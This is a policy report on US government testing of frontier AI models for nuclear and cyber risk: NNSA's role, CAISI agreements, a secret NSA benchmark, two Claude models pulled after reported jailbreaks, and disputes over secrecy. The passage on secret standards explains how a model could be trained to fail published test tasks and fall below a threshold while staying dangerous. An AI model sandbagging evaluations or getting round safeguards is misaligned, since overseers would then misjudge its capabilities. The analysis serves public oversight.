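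A company would have heard about a problem indirectly, through the institute. Agencies had to send the institute their results within 30 days of finishing a test, as far as the rules on classified information allowed. If an agency decided that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would normally pass the finding and any recommendations to the developer. A nuclear finding might therefore lose detail on its way to the institute and again on its way to the company.

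The U.S. Department of Energy welcomed the assignment. In its *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), NNSA administrator Jill Hruby called evaluating AI's potential impacts a government responsibility. The department also published a memorandum of understanding on AI with the Commerce Department (2024) that expressly included NNSA.

It is unclear how much of the testing facility NNSA built. The words "seek to" meant that NNSA had to make an effort but did not have to succeed. Its cloud for Secret/Restricted Data was authorized about 16 months after the 120-day deadline, and when the agency requested modernization money, it described its infrastructure as too limited for rapid evaluation. NNSA may have met the deadline with a smaller facility.

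### The taskforce and the company agreements

In November 2024, the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chaired, to carry out the memorandum. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The Defense Department's members included the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Energy Department brought ten of its national laboratories, which NIST did not name. The members planned to develop tests together and hold joint red-teaming exercises on subjects including nuclear and radiological security.

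The companies still took part through separate agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed theirs with the institute in August 2024. Axios questioned that November whether such partnerships would survive the change of president, but they did. Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. On 5 May 2026 the center also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

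ExecutiveGov reported that by then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. The 2026 agreements also allow specialists from other agencies in the taskforce to take part. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that CAISI would test the models in classified environments.

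In principle, NNSA could test models from five companies through CAISI without negotiating with each one. But NIST said the tests would focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, so CAISI may not have been using the agreements for nuclear work.

### What is still in force

On 5 June 2026, Trump rescinded and replaced Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, and its "associated guidance" with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which mainly concerns the government's own use of AI.

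NNSA therefore no longer has a presidential instruction to evaluate new models within 30 days, to keep a testing facility that can use Restricted Data, or to report to the President. Only the first yearly report came due, in July 2025, and Trump canceled the memorandum about six weeks before the second was due. Biden had not asked for a public version of either report.

Neither the agreements with the five companies nor the Department of Energy's authority over Restricted Data depends on the memorandum. The position of the TRAINS taskforce is less certain. NIST updated its page on 4 May to say that the taskforce had grown to more than ten agencies, but a month later Trump withdrew the memorandum it was meant to carry out. The taskforce has probably continued, because agencies don't need a memorandum to test models together.

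NNSA may also voluntarily continue testing AI models for nuclear risks, and the Department of Energy still describes it as the government's lead on this testing. But an agency can easily postpone voluntary work when money is short, or drop it after a political quarrel such as the one with Anthropic in February.

### Executive Order 14409

Three days before he canceled the memorandum, Trump ordered a different kind of testing. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials until 1 August to set up a "classified benchmarking process" for models' advanced cyber capabilities. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. The officials also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether each model qualifies after consulting other officials.

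The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) described the benefit as an "early look" at powerful models.

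The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory license. A company can withhold its model until release, but it can't stop the NSA from testing it afterward. Breaking Defense (2026) concluded that there was "no opting-out of the NSA oversight". In August the agency's deputy director wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

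| | Nuclear tests under the 2024 memorandum | Cyber tests under the 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | NNSA, for the Department of Energy | The NSA's director, after consulting others |
| Time allowed | 30 days from receiving a model for the first evaluation | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Who learns the results | The AI Safety Institute and, yearly, the President | Developers and researchers, "as appropriate" |
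| Position in late 2026 | Canceled | In force |

### Where nuclear risk fits

Neither the order nor NSPM-11 contains the word "nuclear". The order does not name the Department of Energy, although officials must coordinate with "other agencies, as appropriate", which could include it. A model that was excellent at weapons physics but poor at hacking would not be a covered model. This may matter little for general-purpose models, because those best at hacking tend to be good at science too, but it would matter more for a model built for physics or engineering.

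In NSPM-11, Trump directs the Secretary of Energy to form partnerships with willing companies, which could include "joint AI red-team exercises" and help with vetting staff. These partnerships are meant to protect the companies' technology from theft, not to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The Secretary must also help plan secure computing centers and apply AI to national security through the Genesis Mission. NNSA could use the contacts and computers from this work to test models for nuclear risks, though the public text doesn't require it to.

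Trump also ordered a classified annex to NSPM-11 by early September. It could include an instruction on nuclear testing of AI models, and outsiders would not know.

An exception in NSPM-11 could have protected the tests of Claude if it had existed in February. The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, for example by keeping the power to switch off a model the military depends on. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year for reasons that include "test and evaluation arrangements". An agency could therefore stop buying a company's products and still test its models, although the phrase may cover only tests of products the government wants to use.

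Even if the NSA passed every covered model to NNSA, NNSA would still have at most 30 days to test each one and get its findings through classification review. If that review needed a new ruling, which can take 90 days, the company could release the model two months before learning what NNSA had found.

### What a company learns

Under the order, officials may share "such assessments" with developers "as appropriate", which presumably means results and perhaps some explanation. A company that asks whether its model is covered can expect a yes or no, but it has no stated right to see the benchmark's tasks, its model's score or the threshold.

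Senator Ted Budd wrote in a June letter to the administration, excerpted by the U.S. Senate (2026), that the order let the NSA's director decide when to share assessments. Two companies might therefore receive different amounts of detail about similar models without knowing it.

The participating companies know the procedure. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that met at the White House on 4 August and agreed to the framework, according to Fortune (2026). Smaller AI companies were unhappy that the administration would not publish it, and much of the industry still did not know its thresholds or which models it covered. Forlini (2026) wrote that only a select group of companies would know the details.

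Staff with clearances could learn more, and more easily than in a nuclear case, because secrets about hacking are not normally Restricted Data. If Anthropic still had its Top Secret facility clearance, it was fairly well placed to receive the NSA's results.

A company that learns only the decision about its model, like one that learns only its model's score on a nuclear test, can make only broad fixes. The company can't tell whether the model passed the threshold by finding flaws in old software or by planning an entire attack, and these abilities call for different safeguards.

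### The withdrawal of two Claude models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and gave the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 to selected organizations. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order and before the benchmark was due, Lutnick barred foreign persons from both models. He used the Commerce Department's export-control powers, which required neither the order nor the benchmark. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) explains that Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it couldn't easily tell which of its users were foreign.

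The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* gives the fullest account of the government's reasons. The institute strongly supports the action and relies partly on what is reportedly a leaked copy of Lutnick's letter. It writes that Lutnick acted after learning that users could jailbreak the models, or get around their safeguards on hacking. Officials also feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. Forrest mentions news reports that the government and a company using the models had found a way past some of the safeguards. Neither account mentions a benchmark score or threshold.

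Neither account says whether Anthropic saw the demonstration, but later events suggest that it learned at least roughly what was wrong. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic give the models to certain trusted partners, including their foreign employees, citing "progress" on safeguards and on the risk of the models reaching the wrong users. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later. Anthropic could hardly have made measurable progress against a jailbreak it knew nothing about, unless it tightened all its safeguards at once. If outside users discovered the jailbreak, their prompts had gone through Anthropic's computers, so the company may also have found the method itself.

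An engineer with no clearance can usually reproduce a jailbreak of this kind by typing the same prompts and checking whether the resulting program breaks into a test computer. A nuclear jailbreak would be harder to show the company, because uncleared staff could not see an answer containing Restricted Data. Officials could perhaps share only the prompts, and Anthropic could then block those and similar ones. But the company would not know which part of the answer had worried the government, and a repair might take much longer than 18 days.

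The export controls also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, which made the repair harder. The America First Policy Institute estimates that over half the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals. Some of the people who understood the safeguards best may have lost access to the models when Anthropic needed to fix those safeguards.

Testing under the June order is voluntary, but companies now know from the episode that the government can force them to withdraw a model three days after release. That gives them a good reason to cooperate early, even without a right to see the results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance with the order.

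The tests may miss the strongest models. The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 the models companies used only internally were about two months ahead of public ones. The June order gives the government access to models before a planned release, but it is unclear whether it covers models a company does not plan to release. The export controls named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so they would not have covered a stronger successor on Anthropic's own computers. The gap matters for nuclear risk mainly because a spy could steal an unreleased model, or an employee could misuse it, before any weapons specialist had examined it.

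### The argument over secret standards

Supporters of secrecy can point to two real dangers in publishing tests. A published hacking test may show attackers which methods work, and a published test on nuclear weapons could show a weapon maker which steps matter. Companies could also train their models to do badly on published tasks. Suppose a secret test has 100 tasks, a model can do half of them, and the threshold is 40. If the government published 30 typical tasks from the test, a company could train the model to fail those and leave its other abilities alone. The score would drop from 50 to about 35, below the threshold, but the model would be nearly as dangerous as before.

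Semafor adds that the tests give the government a head start in understanding new abilities to attack and defend computers, which any government would want to keep to itself. Its columnist doubts that there is much to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify an AI model as safe. He still isn't reassured by the secrecy, and notes that regulators don't use secret methods to approve medicines or secret tests to check car safety.

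A medicines regulator can keep some data confidential and still publish its rules. The arguments about attackers and training apply to the tasks in a test, but much less to the framework's rules, such as which kinds of model it covers, how a company can challenge a decision, and which law gives officials their authority. When it tests models for nuclear risks, the government has to keep any Restricted Data secret, but it could publish how many models it tested and whether any finding led to a change.

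The secrecy also has drawbacks for the government. If the NSA's tasks are faulty or the threshold is far too low, independent researchers can't point it out. The Congressional Research Service warns that the program could miss risks if big developers stay out, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short. Outsiders can't check for these problems without the rules and a list of participants.

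Lawmakers of both parties have complained. Budd, a Republican, wrote about reports that CAISI had orders to stop publishing its test findings. If the reports are right, the public is losing unclassified results as well as classified ones. In August, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, attacked the administration's "unfocused, ad hoc approach", Fortune (2026) reported. She and other Senate Democrats argued that unclear rules were driving American companies toward cheaper Chinese models. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), senators asked the administration to work with Congress on a public testing framework set by law. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The same format seems sensible for the framework, since it would let the rules be published separately from classified details.

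More than two dozen organizations from the left and the right asked for publication in September, according to Semafor. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they warned that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government.

### The refusal to release the framework

The nonprofit Protect Democracy had requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, along with the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the program. It sued on 1 September. In its complaint, Protect Democracy (2026) measures the value of the records "in weeks", because new models were already going through the secret review. Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is choosing, without oversight from Congress or outside experts, which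 companies can release products. This overstates the formal position, because the order rules out licensing, but it is closer to the truth after the withdrawal of the two Claude models.

The government produced 132 pages in mid-September. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the framework had been only "very partly" revealed and that almost nobody knew what it contained. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government. But The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration declined on 30 October to release the key documents.

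The government's letter covers 30 records totaling 60 pages, all withheld in full, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One is the review framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another is a seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government identified as the record about its legal authority. The other 28 are mostly emails telling AI companies which trusted partners may use a model before release.

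Officials cited several grounds for withholding the records, including presidential communications, confidential business information and national security. They wrote that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". That phrase falls between the usual definitions of Secret and Top Secret, so it is unclear how sensitive they consider the framework. The case for withholding the emails is easier to understand, because someone trying to steal a powerful hacking model could use a list of companies with early access to choose targets.

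Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds in the documents it reviewed in early November. If Protect Democracy wins, the seven pages may show the terms on which companies hand over their models and what they can expect to hear back. Protect Democracy's narrowed request does not cover the benchmark or anything about nuclear tests.
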